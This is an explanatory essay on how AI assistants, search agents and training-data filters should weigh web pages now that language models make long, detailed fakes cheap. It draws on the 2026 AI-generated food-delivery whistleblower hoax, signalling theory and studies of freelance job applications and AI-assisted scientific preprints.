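# How AI Systems Should Weigh Web Evidence Once Effort No Longer Signals Authenticity

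## When effort stood for authenticity, and why it no longer does

Web evidence is anything a reader finds online and uses to decide whether a claim is true, such as a news article, forum post, leaked memo or product review. Readers almost never see how a text was written, so they judge it partly by its appearance. Effort cues are features that suggest a writer put work into a text, such as length, detail, specificity and polish. They used to help readers judge authenticity because a text with these features took hours or weeks to write, and few people would spend that long on a fake.

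Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar products, now generate such text in minutes. That affects both human readers and AI systems. Products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude search the web to answer questions, and developers collect web pages to train new models. Both uses need some rule, written down or not, for how much weight to give a page.

### The food-delivery hoax of January 2026

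On 2 January 2026, an account named Trowaway_whistleblow posted a confession on Reddit. The writer claimed to be a software engineer about to leave a large food-delivery company, which he did not name. He wrote that the company slowed down standard orders to make priority orders look faster, and that it charged a "regulatory response fee" that paid for lobbying against drivers' unions. He said it also gave a high "desperation score" to drivers who immediately accepted every three-dollar order, then stopped showing them the well-paid ones. According to Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* (2026), the post drew over 87,000 upvotes on Reddit and more than 36 million views on X. Jones (2026) reported in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* that some news outlets lent the allegations credibility before anyone had checked them.

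Casey Newton, who founded the technology newsletter Platformer, describes pursuing the story in *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*. He sent the account his contact details for Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and the whistleblower wrote to him there nine minutes later. Newton promised anonymity but asked for proof of identity, and the man sent a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge with the name blacked out. Newton asked for more, and the next morning he received an 18-page report titled "AllocNet-T: High-Dimensional Temporal Supply State Modeling".

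The report named an Uber "Marketplace Dynamics Group" as its source, was dated October 2024 and had the word "Confidential" on every page. Most of it described a technical architecture for the desperation score, with charts, diagrams and formulas. It also supported every other claim in the Reddit post, including those with no obvious link to the score. Near the end, it described plans to infer drivers' distress from Apple Watch data and to listen through their phones for crying and arguments. Newton has covered technology platforms for years, but the report fooled him at first because it closely resembled AI papers he had read, and he lacked the technical knowledge to see that the content was nonsense.

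Newton's doubts began when he asked the man for a current or former colleague who could help him understand the document, and the man answered, "Not really." Newton then uploaded the badge to Gemini, Google's assistant, which can detect an invisible watermark that Google's image generator embeds in its pictures. The check indicated that Google AI had generated or edited most or all of the image. Newton asked the man for his name and a LinkedIn profile. The man said goodbye and deleted his Signal account a few hours later. A former engineer at a ridesharing company read the document for Newton and pointed out mistakes. The engineer said that such companies write up their experiments in narrowly focused papers and do not write down plans for exploiting drivers or evading regulators.

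Together, eight tests of the post's wording were weaker evidence than Uber's statement that Uber Eats badges do not exist. Reporters at The Verge, a technology site, ran the post's 586 words through eight tools. Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam* reports that five rated the text as probably machine-written, two rated it as human, and ChatGPT's answer favored neither.

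Newton wrote that for most of his career he would have found such a document very believable, mainly "because it would have taken so long to put together". Hardly anyone would once have written 18 technical pages to trick a journalist, but by January 2026 anyone could produce them in a few minutes.

This case shows that an anonymous person with no visible resources could make a document long and technically polished enough to fool, for a while, a reporter who covers these companies for a living. Newton wrote about one fake that he caught, so we can't work out from his account how many others got through, or how many real leaks reporters now reject. We also can't separate the effect of apparent effort from everything else that made the story attractive. Newton admits to wishful thinking, and Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated* (2026) pointed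 to enough real mistreatment of drivers to make the claims sound true. The post convinced far more people than the report did, though it was barely longer than a page, so its success probably came from plausibility and outrage. Apparent effort influenced Newton later, through the 18-page report.

Alex Schultz of the newsletter Hard Reset also exchanged messages with the account. Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam* quotes him as writing that its owner was circulating a fake internal document among journalists. A larger fabrication came to light in October 2026, when OpenAI exposed an Iran-based operation that had used ChatGPT to revise English-language articles. According to Mina's *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (2026), the operators invented seven authors and placed almost 100 articles under their names.

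### How AI systems take in web pages

Newton could question his source. AI systems mostly work from the text alone, and how they get it differs between three arrangements.

An AI assistant is a product that uses a language model to answer users. By itself, the model only continues text, piece by piece, using patterns it learned in training. For recent or obscure matters, most assistants add retrieval. The software turns the question into one or more search queries, sends them to a search engine, and copies passages from the top-ranked pages into the model's input next to the question. The model then writes its answer from the combined text, usually with links. It receives text only from pages that ranked high enough, and often only a few paragraphs of each, perhaps with a title, an address and a date.

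A search agent repeats that loop. After each batch of results, the model chooses a next step, which may be a new query, a page to open in full or a final answer. An agent that started from the Reddit post could look for the companies' replies, find Newton's article and drop the allegation. It could also stop after three news items that all trace back to the same post. Because the model decides when it has enough evidence, a convincing page can both introduce a false claim and end the search that would have corrected it.

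Training data is collected and filtered long before any user asks a question. Crawlers, programs that follow links and save what they find, gather billions of pages. Other programs remove menus, advertisements, duplicates and text in unwanted languages. A quality filter scores the remaining pages and keeps those with high scores, and developers set how often each kind of text will appear in the final mix. Software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well. A false claim that gets through makes the model somewhat more likely to repeat it, usually without any usable record of the page it came from. The filter may miss a retraction on a different page because it scores each page separately.

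Companies already write with large language models in mind. Axios reported that DoorDash, which the post had not named, published a rebuttal on its blog as a central source for customers, journalists and large language models. Both the hoax and the rebuttal could become input for the same models.

### Authenticity and accuracy

The checks that exposed the hoax mostly tested who had made the material. Archivists have long treated this as separate from whether the content is true. The research project InterPARES Trust defines *authenticity* as "the quality of a record that is what it purports to be", free from tampering or corruption. A text is therefore authentic if the person named wrote it, at the time stated and from the knowledge implied. *The Long-Term Preservation of Authentic Electronic Records* distinguishes this from reliability, the trustworthiness of a record as a statement of fact.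 For web pages, "accuracy" is a plainer word for reliability.

Authenticity and accuracy did not always go together in this affair. While the post was spreading, Andrew J. Hawkins of The Verge published a short item that linked to it and asked readers which company they thought it was about. The item was authentic, since Hawkins is a real reporter and wrote it himself, but it passed on a fabrication. Pixel Envy noted that the item was still uncorrected when The Verge published its own debunking. Gemini's verdict on the badge, by contrast, was correct even though a language model generated it.

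Gemini's reply was also authentic, because nobody passed it off as someone else's. Text can be machine-written and still authentic. An employee who writes poor English, or who fears that a manager will recognise his style, might ask a model to rewrite a true complaint, and the result would still be an employee's complaint. The AllocNet-T report was inauthentic because it was presented as coming from inside Uber and did not. Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would therefore not have shown Newton whether the report was authentic.

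Exposing a forger does not settle the facts either. The report mentioned Greyball, a tool that Uber really had used to hide from regulators. To find out whether a particular allegation is false, someone has to check it. Harry Campbell, who runs a website for rideshare drivers, checked the claim about priority orders. He explained in Restaurant Business' *Dubious Reddit post about food delivery strikes nerve* that when a driver carries several orders on one trip, customers who pay the priority fee get their food first, so the post's account was verifiably wrong. It would be wrong even if the author were a real engineer.

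### Forgery before language models

One could object that effort never proved authenticity, since careful forgers were at work long before language models. Newton himself gives two examples. In 2004 the CBS presenter Dan Rather broadcast allegations about President George W. Bush's service in the Texas Air National Guard that relied on forged documents. In 2017 Russian military intelligence leaked emails from Emmanuel Macron's campaign two days before the final vote of the French presidential election, and mixed fake messages with real ones to make the fakes more believable. If determined people could always fake the signs of work, then readers were always wrong to rely on those signs, and the hoax only made the mistake easier to see.

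The objection is right that effort never proved a document authentic, but effort did keep the number of forgeries down. A real engineer who leaks an internal report only has to attach a file, while an impostor used to have to write the report first. Economists and biologists model this difference in effort as costly signalling. The extra work deterred almost everyone except people with a great deal to gain, as in Newton's two older cases, which both concerned a presidency.

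Readers could trust long technical documents because the effort of faking them kept forgeries rare. Suppose a reporter receives 20 long internal documents a year from real employees. If a convincing fake takes weeks to make and only one forger a year sends one, 20 of the 21 documents are genuine. If a fake takes minutes and 40 people send one, only 20 of the 60 are genuine. The share of genuine documents falls from about 95% to 33%, although neither the real documents nor the reporter's judgement has changed.

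Checking evidence has not become easier as quickly as faking it has. Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-writes a newsletter on digital deception, told Newton that language models are "weapons of mass fabrication" because a hoaxer can now take up reporters' time with evidence convincing enough to need a proper review. He guessed that the food-delivery hoax was a prank, while Schultz thought its author meant to defame Uber Eats. In the past, neither motive would have been much of a reason to write 18 pages of formulas.

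Research on lying suggests that detail used to be a real but modest sign of truth. *The first direct replication on using verbal credibility assessment* sets out the reasoning that inventing a rich account should be harder than remembering one. In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that people who judged statements only by how detailed they were sorted lies from truths with 65 to 67% accuracy. People who judged them however they liked were 50 to 52% accurate, which is no better than guessing.

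It is also a cue that a language model can supply. Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, found that judging by detail helped less on another set of personal stories, and not at all once a model had rewritten the invented stories for readers who look for detail. Readers rated the rewritten lies as just as detailed as the true stories, even though the lies averaged 242 words and the true stories 360. When the rewriting was aimed at a computer classifier instead of people, judging by detail still worked. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, report that a language model got 90.6% of lies past an automated lie detector, while people managed 52.7%. All these texts were short personal stories,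 unlike a forged engineering report, but the hoaxer needed the same ability.

Language models also treat specific detail as a sign of honesty. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), models asked to spot deception repeatedly cited it as a reason for believing a statement, and those judgements were right between 57 and 86% of the time. The test included 67 reviews that lacked detail, and all of them were judged deceptive, 13 wrongly.

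If Newton had distrusted every long, detailed, anonymous text, he would have avoided this hoax, but he would also have missed the next real leak. A genuine Uber engineer might well have refused to give his name or involve his colleagues. An AI system needs some replacement for the effort cue to distinguish that engineer from the man who sent the badge, and it will often have to do so without being able to write to either of them.

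## Signaling theory: when a cue separates the genuine from the fake

Signaling theory is the study of how people and animals learn hidden facts about one another from what they can observe, when some would gain by misleading others. Economists developed it to explain hiring, and biologists to explain displays such as the peacock's train. A web reader who judges a page by its length and detail is much like an employer judging a stranger's application, and signaling theory explains when those features help tell genuine pages from fake ones.

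### Spence's job market

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, modelled an employer who cannot tell in advance how productive an applicant will be. The employer sees only attributes such as education and age. Spence used "signals" for attributes that applicants can change, such as education, and "indices" for those they cannot, such as age.

In his example, some applicants produce 1 unit for the employer and the others produce 2. Education does not change anyone's output. Reaching education level y costs a less productive applicant y and a more productive one y/2, where cost includes time and effort as well as money. The employer believes that everyone who reaches some threshold of education produces 2 and everyone else produces 1, and pays wages to match.

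Suppose the threshold is 1.5. A less productive applicant who studies that far earns 2, spends 1.5 and keeps 0.5, so he does better with no education and a wage of 1. A more productive applicant spends only 0.75 and keeps 1.25, so she studies. The employer's belief is right, and the next applicants face the same wages. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, because the two groups behave differently and nobody gains by switching. Any threshold between 1 and 2 has the same result. Below 1 both groups study, and above 2 neither does. In both cases the employer finds that equally educated people differ in output and has to drop the belief.

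The example works because education costs the less productive group more. Spence called this assumption critical. If a signal costs everyone the same, everyone makes the same choice, and the employer learns nothing from the signal.

Spence limited the model to people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation. For them, he wrote, the cost of the signal takes the place of reputation. An anonymous account with one post is an extreme case. In Spence's model, employers also learn how productive each recruit is and correct their mistaken beliefs. Web readers often never learn whether a page was genuine, and a quality filter gets no such feedback unless its developers supply it. A rule that rewards detail can therefore stay in use long after detail has stopped indicating authenticity. Writing can be a signal of Spence's kind, as Galdin and Silbert (2025) argue in *Making Talk Cheap*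 about tailored job applications.

### Why cost alone does not keep signals honest

Biologists came to a similar idea. Zahavi (1975), in *Mate Selection*, suggested that the features animals evolve to attract mates are handicaps that reduce survival, and that they help the choosing sex by testing a mate's quality. He later made the claim more general in a book he co-wrote: "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly" (quoted in Penn and Számadó, 2019, *The Handicap Principle*). Many biologists rejected the idea until Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, gave it a mathematical form.

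In Grafen's model, each male has a hidden quality and chooses how much to advertise, and females estimate his quality from the advertising. In one example, a male's chance of survival is his basic viability raised to the power of his advertising level, which is at least 1. Moving from level 1 to level 2 lowers the chance of survival by one fifth for a male with a viability of 0.8 (to 0.64) and by three fifths for a male with a viability of 0.4 (to 0.16). Extra matings can therefore outweigh the stronger male's loss when they would not outweigh the weaker male's. Grafen concluded that Zahavi had been right and that stable signals must be honest, costly, and costlier for worse males.

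Penn and Számadó accept the model but reject that conclusion. Honesty in the model depends on how much more a weak male would lose by exaggerating, not on how much an honest male loses. They argue that honest males lose something by signaling only because the model separately assumes that the worst males lose nothing. Without that assumption, an honest signal can involve no loss, or even bring an immediate benefit. Zahavi had proposed in 1977 that poor-quality males lose more from the same display, but he and almost everyone else treated this as part of the original handicap idea.

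Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, tested the two explanations against each other with 196 students in Budapest. A computer secretly assigned each sender high or low quality. The sender chose one of two symbols, and a receiver decided whether to hand over a resource worth 1,200 forints to the sender. Receivers did best if they gave it only to high-quality senders. In some rounds, the symbol meant for high quality cost low-quality senders 1,500 forints more than the other symbol, but cost high-quality senders only 200 more. Senders signalled honestly 71% of the time in those rounds, compared with 56% when the symbol cost everyone 1,500 more and 49% when both symbols cost the same.

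The experimenters also varied what high-quality senders paid for their symbol. Honesty stayed between 57% and 60% whether these senders paid a fee, paid nothing or received money, with no statistically significant difference. In this game, therefore, the gap in cost between high- and low-quality senders mattered, rather than the cost itself. Separation was still far from complete, since receivers made the right decision only 58% of the time even with the favourable gap.

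People who write about language models often repeat the older version of signalling theory. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025), for example, says the theory's core predictions include that a signal becomes more credible as its cost rises. That is true only if the extra cost falls more heavily on impostors than on genuine senders.

In *A general signalling theory*, Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) would drop the term "costly signalling" and speak of trade-offs, partly because a signal can also stay honest when genuine senders gain more from it. They predict deception wherever both kinds of sender face the same trade-off. If a harmless butterfly can grow a toxic species' wing pattern on the same terms as the toxic one, both will have it, and birds cannot use the pattern to tell them apart. Similarly, language models let deceptive writers produce long documents on much the same terms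 as genuine ones.

### A witness, a forger and a dossier

Suppose being believed is worth 100 units of effort to anyone who sends a reporter a detailed dossier about a company. A real witness already has the files and needs 20 units to put the dossier together. A forger has to learn the jargon and invent consistent figures, which takes 150. The witness gains 80 by sending the dossier and the forger would lose 50, so only the witness sends one, and the reporter can safely believe it. If a language model cuts the effort to 1 unit for each of them, both gain 99 and both send one.

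Other combinations of costs separate the two senders differently:

| Witness's cost | Forger's cost | Who sends a dossier worth 100? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 150 | Only the witness |
| 90 | 90 | Both |
| 0 | 150 | Only the witness |
| 2 | 15 | Both |
| 1 | 1 | Both |

A dossier that costs the witness and the forger 90 each proves nothing despite the effort involved, and a dossier can be perfectly convincing even if it costs the witness nothing. In the row with costs of 2 and 15, the forger's cost is more than seven times the witness's but still too low to deter someone who stands to gain 100. The dossier separates the two only if the value of being believed is above the witness's cost and below the forger's. A larger prize can therefore make the signal unreliable without any new technology. If being believed were worth 1,000, the forger would have accepted a cost of 150 even before language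 models, as the forgers in the Bush and Macron cases presumably did.

Readers will eventually notice the fakes and trust dossiers less, which lowers the prize, but not by enough to restore separation. If readers gave a dossier only a third of the old weight, it would still be worth about 33 to a forger who spends 1. The witness still has to send detail, because a bare allegation might now make the witness look lazy. Both kinds of sender therefore do the same thing, which economists call a pooling equilibrium.

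### What checking can restore

Separation can come back if a false dossier is cheap to write but expensive to be responsible for. Suppose that someone checks each dossier with probability q, that a check always exposes a forgery, and that an exposed forger gains nothing and loses 500, perhaps in a lawsuit or through dismissal. On average the forger then gets

100(1 − q) − 500q − 1.

This is below zero when q is greater than 0.165, so checking about one dossier in six makes forgery unprofitable. An anonymous forger with nothing to lose gets 100(1 − q) − 1 and stops only when q is greater than 0.99, so almost every dossier would need a check.

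In the model in *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling*, only punishment discourages deception. The agents have no memory of past behaviour and no interest in being truthful, but they are willing to punish anyone who has deceived them. Harsh enough punishment makes signals reliable, while milder punishment leaves some deception. Fraser (2011) argues that signals of this kind should also count as costly signals, since they carry a penalty for liars even if not for honest senders.

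Detail matters here because it gives a checker statements to verify. Suppose each checkable statement in a dossier, such as the date of a meeting or the name of a supplier, has an independent 5% chance that somebody looks it up. With four such statements, the chance of at least one check is 18.5%, enough to deter the forger who could lose 500. It would take 90 statements to deter the anonymous forger. A vague dossier contains nothing to check, so forging one is worthwhile however much the sender could lose.

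Detail can therefore still inform a reader when checking it could catch a lie and the sender has something to lose if caught. Detail that nobody outside the company can check does not put the sender at risk. Most of the detail in the AllocNet-T report was of this kind, and its author had only a throwaway account to lose.

Real checks are imperfect. If a check catches only half of all forgeries, q has to be above 0.33 instead of 0.165. The stake can also deter a genuine source. Suppose a real employee who signs the dossier can expect to lose 120 to retaliation. Sending it would leave him 21 worse off overall, so he keeps quiet, and a reporter who insists on names never hears from him.

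AI systems could raise q, because comparing a page with other sources takes an assistant far less effort than it takes a reporter. But if the assistant finds a fake and merely leaves it out of an answer, the forger loses only the 100, as the anonymous forger does. Deterring forgers at modest rates of checking requires a further consequence, such as a lasting mark against the site or account that published the fake.

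### Talk that costs nothing

On most web pages, a false sentence has always been as easy to write as a true one. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the founding model of cheap talk in 1982. As Számadó and colleagues summarise it, cheap talk can inform when the sender and the receiver want similar things. For example, a railway wants its passengers to arrive on time, so they can believe its posted timetable even though a false one would be just as easy to type.

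Cheap talk tends to break down when interests conflict. *Communication and Common Interest* points out that frequent lying removes the reason to listen, and without listeners there is no reason to talk. *The Peacock, the Sparrow, and the Evolution of Human Language* (Bergstrom, Antia and colleagues, 2001) argues that people can still communicate in language without shared interests. Punishing lies, as in the dossier example, is one way to make that possible.

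Once a detailed dossier takes almost no effort to produce, it is close to cheap talk, and a reader has to ask what the writer would gain if people believed a false version. This is hard to answer on the web because the reader may not know who the writer is, and a forger can pretend to be someone with harmless motives. Even Mantzarlis and Schultz disagreed about the motive behind the food-delivery hoax.

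According to Cronk's *The application of animal signaling theory to human phenomena*, hard-to-fake signals are most useful when senders and receivers conflict as groups but a particular sender and receiver want the same thing. For example, many anonymous tipsters would like to fool a reporter, but a tipster who really is an engineer and the reporter both want the true story published. The engineer needs a signal that the others can't easily fake.

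One way to separate the genuine from the fake is to supply proof. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers of 1981, studied sellers who can keep quiet about their goods but cannot lie about them, because buyers can verify what they disclose. Imagine three sellers whose goods are worth 30, 60 and 90. If all three stay silent, buyers offer the average, 60. The seller with the best goods does better by proving their value. Buyers then offer the two remaining sellers 45, so the one whose goods are worth 60 discloses too. Only the seller with the worst goods stays silent, so buyers are right to treat silence as a bad sign.

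The same reasoning supports Newton's suspicion when his source could not name a colleague. Silence, however, counts against a source only if a genuine one could have given the proof with little effort or risk, and a frightened employee often cannot. The proof must also be impossible to forge, unlike the employee badge, which looked like verifiable disclosure but came from an image generator.

### Two different reasons to trust detail less

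Readers rarely face perfect separation or perfect pooling. A cue usually appears more often in authentic pages than in fabricated ones, and readers can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much it should change their judgment. They start with the prior odds, which are the number of authentic pages for every fabricated one. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the cue on an authentic page divided by the probability of seeing it on a fabricated one. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the odds that a page with the cue is authentic.

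Suppose there are 800 authentic pages on a subject and 200 fabricated ones, so the prior odds that a page is authentic are 4 to 1. If 60% of the authentic pages and 6% of the fabricated ones include detail, the likelihood ratio is 10. The odds that a detailed page is authentic are then 40 to 1, or a 97.6% chance. If language models raise the share of fabricated pages with detail to 55%, the ratio falls to 1.09 and the chance to 81%, hardly more than the 80% the reader started with. If fabricated pages also become four times as common, the prior odds drop to 1 to 1, and a detailed page has a 52% chance of being authentic.

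The two changes are separate, and either can happen without the other:

| | Authentic pages with detail | Fabricated pages with detail | Chance that a detailed page is authentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail is hard to fake | 480 of 800 | 12 of 200 | 97.6% |
| Detail is easy to fake | 480 of 800 | 110 of 200 | 81% |
| Detail is hard to fake, but fakes are four times as common | 480 of 800 | 48 of 800 | 91% |
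| Detail is easy to fake, and fakes are four times as common | 480 of 800 | 440 of 800 | 52% |

When a cue weakens, the reader should sort pages differently. If detail becomes easy to fake and the number of fabricated pages stays at 200, a page without detail has a 78% chance of being authentic, up from 63% when detail was hard to fake. A filter or assistant that kept favoring detailed pages would gain 3 percentage points in the chance that a page is authentic, but would lose many terse, genuine pages.

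A worse base rate lowers the odds that any page is genuine, detailed or not, and better sorting by detail cannot undo that. The reader needs other kinds of evidence. In the worst case in the table, a new cue with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise the probability that a detailed page is genuine to about 92%. Getting back to 97.6% would take a ratio of about 37. Several cues or reports could supply that together, but the reader can multiply their ratios only if they are independent.

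Base rates of fabrication also vary widely across sites and topics. A national court's website contains few fabricated judgments, while anonymous posts about a company in a scandal may include many. Someone trying to deceive an assistant can choose a narrow question on which so few authentic pages exist that ten fabricated ones outnumber them. An average for the whole web would badly mislead a system answering that question.

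Human readers do not seem to adjust much for the possibility that a message is machine-written. Zhu and Molnar showed 647 people an email in one of four imagined situations and asked for their impression of the sender. Under their formula, the impression formed by a reader who is unsure who wrote a message should fall between those of readers who know a human wrote it and readers who know a machine did, weighted by the probability of each. Participants who heard nothing about AI rated the sender almost exactly as participants who knew a human had written the email did, even though 46% of the sample had used AI tools to write messages in the previous two weeks. The study measured warmth towards a sender, not belief in a claim, so it shows only that people do not readily think of the possibility of machine writing.

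### Costs that a language model does not remove

Some attributes of a source are still easier for an authentic sender to show than for a forger to fake. The main ones are reputation, legal liability, time in existence, privileged access and physical presence. They belong to people and organisations, not to texts, so the easiest way to fake any of them is to put someone else's name on a page. Before giving the name any weight, a reader has to confirm that the named person or organisation made the statement, for example by finding it on the organisation's own site.

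Reputation deters lying when a source would lose more in future trust than it could gain from one lie. It fails when the lie is valuable enough or the source plans to abandon its name anyway. Language models also make a reputation easier to build, because they can produce years' worth of harmless posts and articles. The Iran-based operation that OpenAI exposed in 2026 did some of this with its seven invented journalists.

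A record of correct claims is harder to manufacture, but people can still fake one through selection. Someone who opens 1,024 accounts and has each predict a different pattern of results for ten yes-or-no events will own one account with a perfect score. The record is stronger evidence if the reader can see everything the same person published, including the failures.

Legal liability separates honest senders from dishonest ones only if a court can find them and they have something to lose. Uber met both conditions when it stated that Uber Eats badges do not exist, and any employee could easily have exposed a false statement. Still, the company had an obvious interest in denying the story, and a reader should weigh that against its liability. With leaks, the genuine source may face the greater legal risk. A real engineer may have signed a confidentiality agreement and can be sued for telling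 the truth, while an impostor abroad has signed nothing. Requiring anonymous sources to risk legal action would then filter out the genuine ones first.

Age comes closest to what Spence called an index, since nobody can make a website ten years old today. But a deceiver can buy an old domain or account, register names now to use later, or put a false date on a new page. Age is therefore strongest as evidence when an outside record shows that the particular page existed before anyone had a reason to forge it. Such records can help verify claims about old events, but they hardly help with recent news.

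Számadó, Zachar and Penn warn that it is difficult to tell whether an animal cannot fake a signal or could fake it but would lose by doing so. A red deer's roar, for example, may reveal his size for either reason. The same doubt applies to a website's age or a badge. A feature that no forger has bothered to copy may stop being reliable as soon as copying it becomes worthwhile.

Privileged access means knowing something that outsiders could not have known at the time. An insider can easily mention such a fact, while a forger has to guess or steal it. The fact is useful only if somebody can confirm it and it was not already public. The AllocNet-T report's reference to Greyball was not useful in this way, because anyone could have read about Greyball in the news. An AI system without inside knowledge can sometimes wait for confirmation, for example when a page with a securely recorded date contains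 figures that a company publishes a month later. Even confirmed access does not guarantee honesty, since the Macron leakers had genuine emails and still added fakes.

Even with language models, it is still expensive for a forger on another continent to be physically present somewhere. On the web, however, the evidence of presence is usually a photograph, a recording or a description, and software can generate all of these. The evidence is most convincing when the person checking sets the terms, by meeting the source or by asking for a picture of a particular street corner with an object chosen a minute earlier. Even such a picture becomes less convincing as image generators get faster. A search agent that only reads pages can't meet sources or request pictures, so it has to rely on someone who was there and whose name it can trace.

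## Records from hiring and scientific publishing

According to signaling theory, a cue should lose its value once everyone can produce it equally easily. Researchers observed this in an online job market, using the platform's records of every application, how long each one took and whom the employers hired.

### Job applications on Freelancer.com

On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs such as building a website. Workers apply with a short written proposal and a bid, the price they want. Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in April 2023 the platform added its own AI tool, which writes a proposal with one click.

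Galdin and Silbert had a language model answer nine questions about each proposal to measure how well it was tailored to its job. Five were about the particular job, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood the task, and four were about general quality, such as clear English. The job-specific answers counted double, but a worker who had pasted nearly the same text into other proposals got zero for them. Scores ran from 0 to 18. They measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job post and the submission, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

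Even that small effort was informative. When the same worker spent longer on an application, the proposal was usually better tailored, and among hired workers, those who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers could not see the time spent, but they valued the tailoring. On jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring, a typical difference between two proposals, improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by about $26. The general-quality score had no clear value to employers. That fits Spence's model, since a worker can polish one text and paste it into every application.

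The market looked different by 2024:

| Coding jobs on Freelancer.com | Before ChatGPT | After 26 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent on an application | 1.47 minutes | 1.08 minutes |
| Average tailoring score (0 to 18) | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Value of one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value of one standard deviation more reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star result per point of tailoring | +1.7 percentage points | none |

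Workers spent less time on their proposals but tailored them better, and employers gave tailoring less weight. They were right to, because tailoring no longer predicted how well a hired worker would do. Employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, since tailoring scores varied more than before.

For proposals written with the platform's tool, the link between effort and tailoring reversed, so the longer a worker spent on one, the lower it scored. The average score was 11.88. The reversal may be because the tool's drafts closely match the wording of the job post and editing removes some of that wording.

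Other things changed between 2021 and 2024, so Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from the data before ChatGPT. They then simulated the same market without signaling, where employers saw only bids and visible characteristics such as reputation and country. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the most able fifth 19% less often and workers in the least able fifth 14% more often. Nobody has observed these changes in real hiring, and the simulation is more extreme than the real 2024 market, where tailoring still had some value. More able workers were hired less often partly because they tended to have higher costs and could not match the lowest bids. Employers as a group were about as well off, since they paid lower wages for weaker workers, so in such a market they would have little financial reason to pay for a better signal.

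### What the platform's own tool changed

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform around the launch of its tool, using different job categories. They measured tailoring by how closely the important words in an application matched those in the job post. The platform had not announced the tool in advance, and only workers with certain paid memberships could use it. This allowed a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change in tailoring among workers without access from the change among workers with access. The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally.

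Access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average. Many workers with access rarely used it, and the estimated effect of using it was 1.31 standard deviations. Workers who had written the most generic applications gained the most, so careful and careless applicants became harder to tell apart. The estimates assume that the effect of GPT-4, which had come out five weeks earlier, had settled within a month.

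In a simpler before-and-after comparison, the link between tailoring and callbacks (an employer opening a private chat with an applicant) fell by 52% after the launch, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The comparison has no group of employers unaffected by the tool, so it can't separate the tool's effect from that of other language models. The influence of tailoring was also modest before the launch. One standard deviation more tailoring went with a 17% better chance of getting the job, but the average chance was only about 0.6%.

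Employers also gave less credit for tailoring in applications written without the tool. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 36% for these applications, compared with 70% for applications written with it. The tool had written only about one application in six, although some of the others may have come from ChatGPT. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, so people who still tailored their applications by hand benefited less from doing so.

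The decline began in the first month. It was 51% among employers who had hired on the platform before and 29% among the rest. Yet Cui and colleagues found no change in total interviews, hires or completed jobs, or in wages, during the five months after the launch. This is consistent with the simulation, because totals can stay the same while different people get the jobs.

They also found that workers who spent longer revising the tool's drafts received more offers, even among applications from the same worker. Revision may add something that employers notice but tailoring scores don't measure. Workers may also revise more for jobs that suit them.

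### Complex writing in scientific papers

Scientists often post papers online as preprints before other experts review them. For *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 2.1 million preprints dated from January 2018 to June 2024 from the largest repositories for the physical, biological and social sciences.

To detect AI use, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and counted how often each word appeared in the originals and in the rewrites. They used these counts to estimate how much of a later abstract came from a model, and labelled the paper AI-assisted if the estimate was above 10%. This method misjudges some individual papers but can still be useful for averages over thousands. It examines only abstracts, and it misses machine-written text that the authors have heavily edited. Its scores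 had a correlation of 0.64 with those of a commercial detector.

After a scientist's first AI-assisted preprint, output rose by 36% in the physical sciences repository, 53% in biology and 60% in the social sciences, compared with scientists who had no such preprint. Estimates for particular groups of authors ranged from 23.7% to 89.3%. Language models may not have caused all of this increase. Scientists chose when to start using them, and someone having a productive year posts more abstracts that the detection method could flag. The method also counts every co-author as a user, even if only one used a model.

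Kusumegi and colleagues then examined complex writing, which readers tend to take as a sign of good science. They measured complexity by the length of sentences and words. As a proxy for quality, they used whether each preprint posted since the start of 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Among papers without detected AI use, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to be. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same pattern. The pattern also held for promotional language but was much weaker for sentence length alone, so word choice probably accounts for most of it.

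Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex machine-written prose often disguises weak research. That may be right, but neither publication nor referees' scores measure quality independently of the writing, because referees read the prose too and may have marked papers down for sounding machine-written. Among AI-assisted papers, complexity may also reflect how much of the text a model wrote, and authors who leave most of the writing to a model may take less care over their research or have less time for it. Papers posted in spring 2024 also had only a few months to get published, though the result held in comparisons of papers from the same month and field.

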